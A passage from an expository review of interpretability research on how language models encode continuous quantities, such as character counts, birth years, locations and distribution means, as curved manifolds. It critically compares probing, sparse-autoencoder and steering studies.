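Two experiments show that Haiku uses this part of the representation. Gurnee and colleagues first set the leading components of the curve to zero in an early layer. This made the model's predictions much worse when the next token was a line break and hardly affected them otherwise. They then took the text about aluminum and, at its last two tokens in three early layers, subtracted the average representation for the true count and added the average for another count. Changing only the six leading components was enough to change whether the model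 broke the line. However, this swap would work equally well if the counts lay on a straight line, so it does not show that the model needs the curve to bend.

The researchers also trained a classifier with 150 possible answers, one for each count, and its typical error was 5 characters. The linear probe was about as accurate, since an R² of 0.985 corresponds to a typical error of 5.3 characters if the counts are spread evenly from 1 to 150. The probes' accuracy alone gives no reason to suspect a curve.

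### Many counts in few dimensions

Gurnee and colleagues explain the twists as a compromise. On a straight line, 150 counts spaced δ apart take up a length of 149δ, so either some vectors become very long or neighbouring counts become hard to tell apart. Models also rescale their vectors before using them, which removes most of the information in a vector's length, and the directions of the points on a straight line span at most 180 degrees.

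At the other extreme, each count could have its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. This would keep the counts far apart, but it would take up 150 dimensions. It would also make the representation fragile, because miscounting by one character would move it as far as miscounting by a hundred.

A curve with ripples avoids both problems. If the counts go once around a circle, 2.4 degrees apart, and their vectors have length 1, neighbours are 0.042 apart. If the vectors still have length 1 but are split equally among three circles, which the counts go around once, twice and three times, the distance between neighbours rises to 0.090. This takes six dimensions instead of two.

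The drawback is some confusion between distant counts. In this example, the cosine similarity of two counts falls to −0.44 when they are 75 degrees apart on the slowest circle, rises to just above zero near 127 degrees and then falls again. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern, called ringing, in Haiku. Each of the 150 classifiers responds most strongly to its own count and less to nearby counts, but its response partly recovers for counts further away.

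They also simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions. Each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled all the others, and the points settled into a rippled curve. A shorter range of attraction or more dimensions made the curve bend more.

The simulation shows that, with few dimensions available, ripples arise when the representations of neighbouring counts are optimised to be similar and those of all other counts to be dissimilar. It does not show that training optimises for this. But the explanation also implies that a shorter scale should need fewer dimensions, which fits the researchers' finding for Haiku's separate representation of the number of characters remaining on the line. They measured it only below 40 characters, and two components held 92% of its variation. Karkada and colleagues derive similar waves from how often words occur together, but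 their theory does not apply directly because the text contains no word for the current line's length.

### Comparing the count with the line width

The bends also help the model compare two quantities. Haiku stores the width of a finished line on a second curve, at the line break that ends the line. Attention then has to compare this width with the current count. Each layer's attention consists of several units called heads. A head gives every earlier token a score and takes most of its information from the tokens with the highest scores. The score is the inner product of two vectors, one computed linearly from the current token's representation and the other from the earlier token's.

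A head that detects the end of a line should give the last line break a high score when the count i is slightly below the width k. On a circle this is easy. Put the count at the angle iα and the width at the angle kα, and let the head turn the first by a further εα. The inner product is then

cos((i + ε − k)α),

which peaks at i = k − ε for every line width. With several circles, the head turns each by its own angle, and the peak becomes narrower.

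Haiku contains heads that do this. Before such a head transforms them, the directions for count and width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25, and the best match is between equal numbers. Afterwards the similarity reaches nearly 1, and each count best matches a slightly larger width. This is possible because Haiku's curve is close to one made of sine and cosine waves, which a linear map can slide along itself. No linear map can do that for most rippled curves. Sine and cosine waves account for at most 10% less of the variation in Haiku's curve than the same number of principal components.

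One attention head is not enough to separate all the counts of remaining characters. The first one Gurnee and colleagues examined gives similar outputs for 5 and 17. Two more heads in the same layer shift the curves by different amounts, and their outputs vary most over other ranges. The sum of the three heads' outputs separates all the counts.

Gurnee and colleagues argue that none of this would work on a straight line, because the inner product of two numbers is their product, which keeps growing and has no natural threshold. The argument is incomplete, because if the representations also contain a constant, a head can compute i − k as the inner product of (i, 1) and (1, −k). Attention could turn this difference into a threshold, since the head would attend mainly to the last line break once its score exceeded those of other tokens. The difficulty of fitting 150 distinguishable counts on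 a line therefore explains the bends better than the comparison itself does.

### Pieces in the model or in the dictionary

Three claims about these results are easy to confuse:

- The representation follows a smooth curve.
- The model builds the representation out of separate pieces, one for each range of counts.
- A tool that looks for sparse features cuts a smooth curve into pieces.

The claim about the tool assumes a smooth curve, so there are two possibilities to compare. Gurnee and colleagues treat the curve and the features as two descriptions of the same object. They prefer the curve when they can find it, because the feature description has many more parts and interactions, a burden they call a "complexity tax". If the features overlap and fade into one another, the two descriptions can give exactly the same points. But features that are distinct parts of the model should have testable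 consequences.

| Test | Smooth curve, cut up by the tool | Separate pieces in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Plot the representations of single texts | They spread out along the whole curve | They gather in a few places |
| Shift a representation slightly along the curve | The effect on the output is similar everywhere | The effect is small within a piece and large at its edge |
| Train a different kind of dictionary | The boundaries move | The boundaries stay where they are |

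The linear probe's accuracy does not show whether the model represents character count as a continuous quantity. If the model only sorted each text into one of ten 15-character intervals and gave each interval its own direction, a linear probe would still reach an R² of 0.99, with a typical error of 4.3 characters.

Smooth averages are only slightly better evidence. If the model sometimes put a text into the wrong interval, the average would move gradually from one interval's position to the next, but in nearly straight segments with corners at those positions. The curve that Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt from ten features has such corners, but the original averages bend more smoothly, which suggests that the corners come from the dictionary. Plotting single texts would be a stronger test. So would measuring the model's sensitivity along the curve, which is how Gupta and colleagues found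 seven separate places on the ring of weekdays.

Haiku assembles the curve from the outputs of attention heads. For about the first four tokens of a line, one head in the first layer attends to the last line break, and its output indicates a character count of 5 to 20. As the line gets longer, the head's attention moves to the most recent tokens, and its output shifts towards a count of about 40, with a correction for long or short tokens. Other heads make a similar shift at other points in the line.

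Each of these outputs moves almost along a straight line, and only their sum is curved. Together they resemble a threshold code with gradual thresholds. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97. These results don't show that the ten sparse features are units of the model, because a head that shifts from one level to another works differently from a feature that switches on and off again.

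### Dictionaries trained on known curves

Gurnee and colleagues found very similar intervals with crosscoders of three sizes, as expected if the ten intervals belong to the model rather than to a particular dictionary. They call this division canonical and suggest that the start of the line, where the count is always near zero, anchors it. Some features did divide further. Three covered much the same range of counts, but one of them was more active on long lines and another was most active near the end of a line.

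The agreement among the three dictionaries is weaker evidence than it seems, because they differ only in size. A method that favors sparse features may divide the same smooth curve in the same places every time.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, avoided this problem by testing sparse autoencoders on shapes that they had designed themselves. They placed 48 shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and line segments, in a space of 128 dimensions. Each data point was the sum of points on a few of the shapes, plus noise. The autoencoders had 512 features, and the researchers varied how many could be active at once. They distinguish three outcomes:

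| Outcome | How the features represent a shape |
|---|---|
| Capture | A small, fixed group spans the shape, and the same features are active everywhere on it |
| Shattering | Different features cover different parts, with little overlap |
| Dilution | Many overlapping features are active, and no small group is enough |

The autoencoder broke the shapes into pieces when very few features were active, captured them when a moderate number were active, and diluted them when many were. The shapes were continuous by construction, so the pieces must have come from the autoencoder. Finding limited-range features in a language model's dictionary is therefore not evidence that the model itself stores a quantity in pieces.

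Bhalla and colleagues also prove that a dictionary that rebuilds the data accurately can capture the curve with k features alone, provided that those features span the space containing the curve and that no two features in the dictionary have a cosine similarity of 1/(2k − 1) or more. For a curve in six dimensions, the limit is 1/11, or about 0.09. The proof uses an idealised way of computing activations that allows negative values. In a standard sparse autoencoder, activations are never negative, so two perpendicular features could cover only a quarter of a circle around the origin.

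In practice, capture seems to be rare. Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and examined quantities such as temperature, age, colour and years. The autoencoders needed many more features to rebuild each curve well than the curve had dimensions, which is dilution. Most of them represented years with features for the decade and features for the last digit. The last-digit features became active again every ten years, so they did not cover a limited range of years.

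The boundaries also depended on the autoencoder. In the space around the weekdays, some autoencoders separated the days by angle and others by straight cuts. Their feature directions matched only weakly, but their activations along a given curve, taken together, agreed well, as one would expect if they cut the same curve in different ways. This agreement is better evidence than that among Gurnee and colleagues' crosscoders because it compares tools with different biases, although it concerns other quantities in another model.

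To tell the three outcomes apart without knowing the curve, Bhalla and colleagues look at which features are active together. They fit an Ising model, a model from physics that gives each pair of features a coupling. The coupling is positive if the two are active together more often than expected given the other features, and negative if they exclude each other. Capture produces mostly positive couplings, shattering produces negative ones and dilution produces a mixture. For colours, weekdays and temperature, the couplings also showed which features belonged to the same curve, whereas the similarity of the features' directions, which Engels and colleagues had used to find circles, did not. However, the comparison covered only three features per curve, and the couplings describe the dictionary, so they cannot show whether the model itself has separate pieces.

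Modell's method looks for the curve directly and needs no dictionary. It describes the part of the representation that depends on a quantity z as

φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + … + u_d f_d(z).

where f₁, f₂ and so on are the functions of z that it has learned to read with linear probes. It finds each fixed direction u by regressing the representations on the corresponding function.

For the release dates of songs, films and books, the first function was very close to the date itself. The decade-like functions appeared only after Modell rotated the axes, which does not change the curve. The same points look like a smooth path in one set of axes and a series of decades in another, and a sparse autoencoder is designed to favour the second. Modell's method has the opposite bias because it penalises functions that bend sharply. But it sets the strength of the penalty from the data, and its functions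 can change several times a year, so it could have found sharp steps between decades if the data had clearly contained them.

### One probe for each value

The 150 classifiers make it possible to study a curve without sparse features or a penalty on bends. Each count c has its own weight vector w(c), and if neighbouring counts have similar weight vectors, these vectors trace a path of their own. Yocum, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields*, call this approach linear field probing. A linear field probe has a direction Ψ(z) for every value z, rather than the single direction that an ordinary linear probe has for the whole quantity. The score of the value z for a representation x is the inner product x·Ψ(z).

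For a fixed x, these scores form a function of z. If Ψ(z) moves along a straight line, every such function is also a straight line, but if Ψ(z) follows the parabola (z, z²), the function can peak in the middle. Yocum and colleagues prove in general that the shape of the path determines which functions the scores can form. The unembedding vectors of a model with one token per number are a family of this kind, so they had to lie on a parabola to produce bell-shaped predictions.

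The probes collapse to one direction if the representation curve is straight. A standard result about classifiers shows why. Suppose the representations for each value c scatter around their average μ(c) in a bell-shaped cloud, and the cloud has the same shape S (its covariance matrix) for every c. The best weights are then

w(c) = S⁻¹μ(c).

If the averages lie on a straight line with equal steps u, each step in c changes the weights by the same vector S⁻¹u. The classifiers then share one component and differ only in their constants and in how much weight they give the direction S⁻¹u. A middle value of c can still get the highest score because of the constants, which softmax predictions usually lack. If the averages lie on a curve, the weights do too, and both curves span the same number of dimensions.

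Haiku's classifiers do not collapse. The first six principal components of their 150 weight vectors account for 82% of the variation. The figure for the averages is 95%, but the two are hard to compare because multiplying by S⁻¹ stretches some directions more than others.

Sarfati and colleagues applied linear field probing to Llama-3.2 as it read numbers drawn from normal distributions with means from 300 to 700. A classifier identified which of nine means the distribution had, with an accuracy of 0.87 at the first layer and 0.99 at the last. The classifier's weight vectors changed smoothly with the mean, and the researchers could estimate the vector for 350 by interpolating between those for 300 and 400. Weight vectors for unrelated categories, such as cats, dogs and horses, would have no such order. The results are therefore evidence against the means being represented as unrelated categories,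 but they would also hold if the means were represented along a straight line.

To test whether a single direction encodes the mean, Sarfati and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish means of 300 and 350, then applied it to other pairs. It was less accurate on pairs further from the training pair, which they took as evidence of curvature. This inference requires adjusting the threshold for each pair. A probe trained on 300 and 350 puts its threshold near 325, so without an adjustment it could not tell 600 from 650 even if the encoding were straight.

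The weight vectors spanned more dimensions with each layer until the last, where the number dropped. This drop would fit the derivation for bell-shaped predictions, which needs only one direction when the spread is fixed. But Sarfati and colleagues point out that the last layer often behaves unusually for reasons nobody has explained precisely.

### "Between 35 and 55" as a two-valued concept

A count either lies between 35 and 55 or it does not, so the interval is a concept with two values, like gender. This might seem to bring character counts within reach of the two-valued theories. However, such a concept already requires more than a straight line. The activation of a sparse feature starts from a weighted sum of the representation's coordinates. Along a straight line, a weighted sum can't be higher at 45 than at both 20 and 120. With a second coordinate for the square of the count, it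 can:

(c − 35)(55 − c) = 90c − c² − 1925

is positive only between 35 and 55. A feature that is active only in the middle of a scale is therefore evidence of a bend, as long as nothing else in the texts varies with the count.

Intervals also break the assumption that concepts can vary independently. If the counts are spread evenly from 1 to 150, "between 35 and 55" and "between 45 and 65" correlate at 0.45, because both are true from 45 to 55. "Between 35 and 55" and "between 75 and 95" are never true together. If ten intervals cover the whole scale and each overlaps only with its neighbours, at most 19 of the 1,024 combinations of true and false can occur, compared with 11 for ten thresholds. The causal inner product of Park and colleagues makes concepts perpendicular only if they can vary independently, so it does not determine the angles between neighbouring intervals.

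Unlike "male", an interval has no opposite. A count outside 35 to 55 could be 20 or 120, and on a curve the steps from 45 to these two counts point in different directions. The later theory by Park and colleagues, for attributes such as being an animal, does not require opposites, but it assigns the same value to every member of a category. A limited-range feature is more active towards the middle of its interval than at the edges. The relative activations of two neighbouring features indicate where the count lies between them, and recording only whether each feature is on loses this information.

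Goodfire's *Can SAEs capture neural geometry* says that researchers initially hoped each feature would represent a single concept, and that its activation would measure something like the concept's intensity. But higher activation of a limited-range feature does not mean more characters. For example, the activation of the feature for 35 to 55 characters rises as the count goes from 36 to 45, then falls as it goes from 45 to 54.

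One concept in line breaking, whether the next word fits, is two-valued and suits the log-odds algebra much better. In the aluminum example, it decides whether the next token is the line break or the start of the word. Gurnee and colleagues found that, about 90% of the way through Haiku's layers, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next token varied in nearly perpendicular directions, and both curves bent only moderately over the range from 1 to 15. A flat boundary could therefore separate the combinations in which the word fits from those in which it is too long.

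On real text, a classifier based on this boundary and only three dimensions reached an AUC of 0.91, meaning that a randomly chosen position before a line break scored higher than a randomly chosen other position 91% of the time. Some errors occur because Haiku does not always predict the next word correctly. At the final layer, the log-odds of the line break against the word has to be a weighted sum of the representation's coordinates, as it does for any two tokens. This constrains how the model represents the result of the comparison, but not how it represents the count in layer 2.

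## Changing a quantity by intervention

Gurnee and colleagues swapped one character count for another inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, but this would have worked on a curve of any shape. Steering in a straight line is a more demanding test. If a model encodes a quantity along a straight line, adding a fixed vector should change the quantity by the same amount from any starting point and change nothing else.

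### Later birth years for Karl Popper

The best evidence in favour comes from Heinzerling and Inui's *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024). They asked models questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" and then tried to change the answers. They studied birth years, death years, populations, elevations, longitudes and latitudes, with 1,000 well-known people or places for each. For every question, they saved the model's numeric answer and the representation at the last token of the name, about 30% of the way through the layers.

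They analysed these data with partial least squares, a regression method that finds directions in which the representations vary together with the answers. In Llama 2 13B, seven directions predicted the birth years with an R² of 0.91. The R² was at least 0.79 for every other property except elevation, for which it was 0.43. The regression combines the seven directions into a single weighted sum, so needing seven doesn't show that the birth years lie on a curve.

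To change an answer, Heinzerling and Inui added a multiple of one direction to the representations of the name and the tokens next to it, in five consecutive layers. The table shows the birth year Llama 2 13B then gave for Popper, who was born in 1902. A strength of 1 corresponds to the largest value in the training data.

| Strength | −1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
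| First direction | 1815 | 1619 | 1887 | 1902 | 1902 | 1932 | 1932 | 1941 | 1941 |
| Fifth direction | 1880 | 1882 | 1882 | 1902 | 1929 | 1957 | 1968 | 2012 | 2012 |

The rank correlation between strength and answer was 0.98 for the fifth direction and 0.91 for the first, although the first varies most closely with the answers. Properties that were easier to predict were also not always easier to change. For 100 people or places not used to fit the regression, the average rank correlation was 0.88 for elevation, the hardest property to predict, but only 0.65 for population, which was much easier to predict. It was 0.84 for birth years and 0.55 for longitude.

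*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) uses the same birth-year data to study why some accurate probes steer badly. Its title attributes this to fitting probes without a penalty on large weights. To measure success more finely, the researchers end the prompt with "was born in 19" and compute the expected decade from the probabilities of the ten digits. This average can move gradually even while the most likely answer stays the same.

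Moving along the directions also affected other properties. In Llama 2 13B, the average rank correlation was 0.85 for the property Heinzerling and Inui were trying to change and 0.58 for the others. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.65 and 0.53. Some side effects are reasonable, since someone born later should usually also die later. But Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model may have a general direction from small to large, which it turns into years or metres depending on the question. Moving along such a direction would change the answer about Popper's birth without changing anything specific to birth years.

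### Moving Tokyo towards Buenos Aires

In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of cities from the representations of two fairly small models, GPT-Neo and DeBERTa-v2. They then used the probes' errors to change each city's representation step by step, so that the predicted location moved closer to the city's true location or further away from it.

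When GPT-Neo had to complete a sentence saying which country a city is in, 80 intervention steps towards the true location raised its accuracy by only 0.0018, while 80 steps in the opposite direction lowered it by 0.50, to almost zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already using the location about as well as it could, so only the steps away from the true location made a visible difference.

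However, the two changes were probably very different in size. With a linear probe and squared errors, each step towards the true location removes a fixed share of the remaining error, so the steps shrink, while steps in the other direction keep growing. If each step changes the error by 5%, 80 steps reduce an error of 5 degrees to less than 0.1 degrees, or increase it to about 250 degrees, which puts the probe's output outside the range of possible latitudes. A change that large could ruin the model's answer even if the model never used the probe's directions. Random changes of the same size would be a useful comparison. Chen and colleagues tested random noise in a related experiment and found no effect, but there they measured the accuracy of a separate country classifier that they had trained on GPT-Neo's last layer.

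In a more specific test with that classifier, Chen and colleagues changed the representation of Tokyo until the probe placed it in Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose, and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell. This is good evidence that the later layers use something related to location, because random damage would not specifically raise the scores for South American countries. But the classifier still chose Japan, so moving the coordinates to another continent changed only part of what the model represents about Tokyo's location.

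### Why a rising answer does not imply a straight line

A rank correlation does not measure the size of the changes. The model's answer for Popper's birth year stayed at 1968 when the strength rose from 0.6 to 0.7, then jumped by 44 years at 0.8. In the other direction, it fell by 20 years at the first step and by only two more over the next nine. The answer for the population of Zittau, a German town, went from 40,000 to 10 million after a single step and later reached 7.5 billion. Heinzerling and Inui conclude that the effect is monotonic (it keeps going in one direction) but not linear. They suspect that some of the jumps occur because models are more likely to output common numbers, such as the population of China or of the whole Earth.

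A monotonic effect is even compatible with a strongly curved encoding. Suppose a model represents a quantity from 0 to 180 as an angle on a half circle, and uses the angle of whatever point it receives. Moving in four equal steps along the straight line from 30 to 150 then gives

30, 49, 90, 131, 150.

The rank correlation is 1, but the two middle steps are more than twice as large as the outer ones. The halfway point is only half as far from the centre as any point on the curve, so the model has to process a representation that no ordinary text would produce. On the line from 0 to 180, which passes through the centre, the answer jumps directly from one end to the other.

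A direction can also affect how a model uses a date without changing the date. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) identifies a single direction in OLMo 2 7B that represents the tense associated with a year. Tense has two values here, past and future, and a vector that makes the model use the future tense for 1985 need not change 1985 to any particular year.

Equal steps are easier to obtain when the quantity is itself a log-odds. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, changed how strongly a verb favours one sentence structure over another, and the model's preferences shifted accordingly. If the next token decides between two structures, this preference is the log-odds of two tokens, and adding a fixed vector at the final layer changes it by the same amount every time. It varies continuously, but it fits the log-odds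 theories much better than a birth year does. For behaviours in general, Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that steering was less reliable when a single direction separated the examples poorly.

### Steering a predicted mean

None of these experiments measured how the uncertainty of the model's answer changed. Sarfati and colleagues measured it in a task where both the answer and its uncertainty are known. In this task, the billion-parameter Llama-3.2 reads about 100 random numbers from a normal distribution and predicts the next one. The researchers examined the representations at the commas, where the model is about to write a number.

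For distributions with means from 300 to 700 and a spread of 100, the representations followed a clearly curved path in a plot of their principal components. For a mean of 500 and spreads from 20 to 200, they followed another curve, roughly perpendicular to the first. Other models in the Llama, LFM and OLMo families had similar curves. The mean is still easy to read from the representations, since the classifier for nine means was already 87% accurate at the first layer.

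Sarfati and colleagues also tested whether the effects of mean and spread add up. They added the change in the representation when only the mean changes to the change when only the spread changes, and found that the sum did not match the change when both vary. This mismatch need not indicate curvature, because exact bell-shaped predictions would also fail the test. For a mean m and spread s, the text's coordinates would be m/s² and −1/(2s²), and changing either quantity alone would move the representation along a straight line. The changes still wouldn't add up, because the mean depends on the ratio of the coordinates. For example, starting from a mean of 500 and a spread of 100, adding the separate changes for a mean of 700 and a spread of 200 gives the coordinates of a distribution with a mean of 1,300 instead of 700.

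In the main experiment, Sarfati and colleagues tried to change a predicted mean from 300 to 500 without changing the spread of 100. They subtracted the average representation for a mean of 300 from the average for 700 and added part of this difference to the representation of a text with a mean of 300. The predicted mean moved to 500, but the spread became much larger. When they instead moved the representation along a smooth curve through the averages for the means in between, the spread stayed close to 100.

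They repeated the comparison with directions taken from the classifier's weights. Adding the difference between the weights for 700 and 300 also widened the prediction. Following a path along the gradual change in the weights from one mean to the next kept the spread nearly constant, but only for means between 300 and 500.

The model also makes wide predictions when it moves from one mean to another without intervention. In another experiment, it read 1,000 numbers from a distribution with a mean of 300, followed by numbers from one with a mean of 700. Its predicted mean moved quickly to 700, while its spread first grew and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. An ideal observer who assumed that all the numbers came from a single distribution would have moved much more slowly, with a predicted mean of only 392 after 300 of the new numbers. The straight path fails at the researchers'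 task of keeping the spread fixed, but that failure doesn't show that the path takes the model into a state that ordinary text could never produce.

### Why the prediction might widen

The wider prediction seems to contradict the earlier calculation, in which averaging the vectors for bell-shaped predictions around 300 and 700 gives a prediction with a mean of 500 and the same spread. That calculation applies to the vector that the model multiplies by the unembedding vectors, so whether the two conflict depends on where the researchers steered.

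Sarfati and colleagues describe their vectors as last-layer representations, and their definitions place a normalisation step between these and the unembedding vectors. Their layer numbering, which runs from 0 to 15, supports this reading. Layer 0 cannot be the model's input, because every comma enters the model as the same vector and a classifier could only guess from that vector. Layer 15 is therefore the output of the last of the model's 16 layers, followed only by the normalisation.

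The normalisation alone could distort the result, but it could not widen an exact bell curve. In Llama models, it divides a vector by its overall size and then multiplies each coordinate by a fixed weight. The midpoint between two vectors is never longer than their average length, and it is shorter if they point in different directions. Dividing by this smaller length makes all the scores larger than plain averaging would, which narrows the prediction. If the vectors for 300 and 700 are equally long and 60 degrees apart, the spread at the midpoint falls from 100 to 93. If their lengths differ, the mean also moves towards the number with the longer vector.

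A representation's length may have more complicated effects when researchers steer in earlier layers. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, note that adding a vector to a representation changes both its direction and its length. In seven models, the direction carried most of the information about a concept, but the length affected how stable the steering was.

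Heavier tails are a more likely cause. With double-exponential predictions, the spread at the midpoint rises from 100 to about 174. With the Student's t distribution from the earlier table, with three degrees of freedom, it rises from about 129 to about 201 on a scale from 0 to 999. In both cases, the prediction around 300 leaves too much probability on large numbers and the one around 700 leaves too much on small numbers, so their combination stays wide.

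An ideal observer's uncertainty would not produce tails this heavy. After 100 numbers, the ideal prediction has about 99 degrees of freedom and is almost normal, so averaging would only widen it from about 101 to 107. Llama's tails would have to be heavier for some other reason, which is possible because Sarfati and colleagues measured fit in a way that gives rare numbers very little weight, and training only weakly constrains the probabilities of those numbers.

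This explanation is a conjecture, since the experiments did not test what causes the widening. One could test it without steering by taking the model's ordinary predictions for means of 300 and 700, multiplying the two probabilities of each number, taking the square root and rescaling. If the result is already much wider than 100, the tails cause the widening. Otherwise, the cause must be how the researchers built or applied the steering vector.

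### Straight paths in two spaces

In their 2026 paper, Park and colleagues explain why no single notion of a straight path suits every purpose. Besides its representation λ, they give each text a second set of coordinates, which they call its dual:

φ(λ) = Σ P(y | λ) γ(y).

The vector φ is the average of the unembedding vectors, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each token. A straight path in λ generally corresponds to a curved path in φ, and vice versa.

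The two kinds of path also have different midpoints. Halfway along a straight path in λ, the model favours outputs that are plausible at both ends, like the black-and-white dog in the earlier example. Halfway along a straight path in φ, it favours outputs that are plausible at either end. Park and colleagues express this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)],

which is large if Q gives a low probability to something that is common under P. The midpoint in λ has the smallest average divergence from itself to the two ends, so it must avoid outputs that either end considers nearly impossible. The midpoint in φ has the smallest average divergence from the ends to itself, so it must not leave out anything that is likely at one of them.

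For bell-shaped predictions, we can also calculate the midpoint in φ. The token for a number k has the coordinates k and k², so the dual coordinates are the mean of the predicted number and the mean of its square. Between predictions with means of 300 and 700, both with a spread of 100, the midpoint again has a mean of 500, but its spread is 224 because it covers both 300 and 700. This simple model allows only a single hump, so the midpoint is one wide hump. A model with more freedom could come closer to two separate humps. The straight path in λ is the right one for changing the mean without changing the spread, at least at the final layer.

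Park and colleagues recommend the dual space for a different task, steering with a linear probe. Because a probe's weights β measure λ, their method, dual steering, adds a multiple of β to φ(λ) rather than to λ. They prove that this finds the representation whose prediction diverges least from the original, among all representations that give the probe a chosen reading.

A stronger theorem holds for two-valued concepts. If the concept is gender and the text is "He is my", ideal steering would move the probability of "father" to "mother" and leave the probability of "friend" unchanged. Under the theorem's conditions, dual steering changes the concept by the desired amount while disturbing the rest of the prediction as little as possible. In tests on Gemma 3 4B with concepts such as verb endings and English against French, dual steering disturbed the rest of the prediction less than ordinary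 steering did. In one example, ordinary steering from "maintain" to "maintains" gave a lot of probability to the unrelated word "to" along the way.

This stronger form of the theorem does not extend to quantities. It requires every token either to belong to a counterfactual pair or to be unrelated to the concept, but a number such as 300 has no single partner. It also requires the probe to be exact for every possible representation, and a probe for the mean that works perfectly on texts with a spread of 100 is wrong for other spreads.

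In the bell-shaped example, dual steering can fall far short of the intended change in the mean. Suppose the probe reads the first coordinate, m/s², and an engineer wants to raise the mean from 300 to 500. With a spread of 100, this means raising the reading from 0.03 to 0.05. Dual steering achieves that reading with a mean of only 306, by reducing the spread to 78. It does so because narrowing the prediction changes it much less than moving it by 200, and the method makes the smaller change. Adding to the first coordinate of λ directly would give a mean of 500 and keep the original spread.

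This analysis applies only to vectors that enter a softmax directly, and Park and colleagues leave earlier layers to future work. Most steering takes place in those earlier layers, where a straight path has no guaranteed meaning in either space.

### Following the curve in other tasks

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, published in May 2026, compares straight and curved paths in layer 28 of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The model answered simple questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as how old Bob is if Alice is 7 and he is 5 years older. The researchers averaged the representations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They also fitted a curve through the model's average predictions, treating each prediction as a point whose coordinates are the square roots of the probabilities.

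They then moved the representation from one answer to another, either in a straight line or along the curve, and checked the model's prediction at 50 points along the way. On the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. On a straight path, the most likely answer often jumped between days that are not adjacent, and near the middle an unrelated token was sometimes more likely than any of the possible answers.

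The researchers measured how far the steered predictions were from the curve of ordinary predictions. They also ran the experiment in reverse. They chose a path along the curve of predictions and searched for representations that would produce it, then checked how closely these followed the curve of representations.

| Task | Distance from ordinary predictions, straight path | Same, curved path | R² of the search result with the curve | R² of a straight path with the curve |
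|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

On average, the distance was 2.8 times as large on straight paths as on curved ones. But the curved path has a built-in advantage, because it runs through or close to the average representation for every answer in between. Moving along it from Monday to Thursday inserts something very close to the model's own representations of Tuesday and Wednesday. A fairer test would leave some ages out when fitting the curve and check whether the model still predicts them at the right points.

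The reverse experiment is more convincing, because the researchers started the search from the predictions and did not aim for the curve of representations. However, they searched only within 32 dimensions they had already chosen from the representations. The result was also weakest for ages, the task that most resembles a continuous quantity.

The study also reports that distances along the two curves have correlations of 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months and 0.999 for letters and ages. For ages, straight-line distances between representations had a correlation of only 0.36 with distances along the curve of predictions. The high correlations are little evidence that the two curves have the same shape, because distance along a curve depends on how the points are spaced and not on how the curve bends. A tight coil and a straight line would have a correlation of 1 if the points on each were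 evenly spaced.

Unrelated tokens in the middle of a straight path are not clear evidence of a curve either, because a straight encoding could also produce them. Suppose the final layer encoded ages along a straight line, and its predictions were bell curves with a standard deviation of five years. Halfway between 36 and 91, the combined probability of all ages would fall to less than a millionth of its original value before rescaling, so almost any other word could become the most likely prediction. The jumps between distant answers are harder to reconcile with a straight line, since exact bell curves would make 63 and 64 the most likely ages at that point. But tails of a different shape might produce these jumps, as they might the widening in Llama-3.2.

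Another experiment tested whether an intervention can change one quantity without changing another. The model read a random walk on a 5 × 5 grid in which arbitrary words stood for the squares. The representations formed a curved surface, and moving along it in one direction changed the predicted row but hardly affected the column. Along straight paths, the prediction again jumped from one end to the other.

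The researchers also steered the position of a car in a valley, which is continuous, unlike a weekday or a letter, in a small video model that predicts the next image. Steering along the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill, while steering along a straight path made it blur or appear in an ambiguous place before jumping to its destination. These images are better evidence than the reported correlation of 0.99 between distances in representation and in prediction. Those distances were bound to be closely related because the researchers calculated the predicted positions from the distances between representations.

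In all of the language tasks, the quantity the researchers changed was also the model's next word. They leave to future work quantities that a model uses only as an intermediate step. For example, a model might use the latitude of Paris to decide whether a story set there in January should mention snow.
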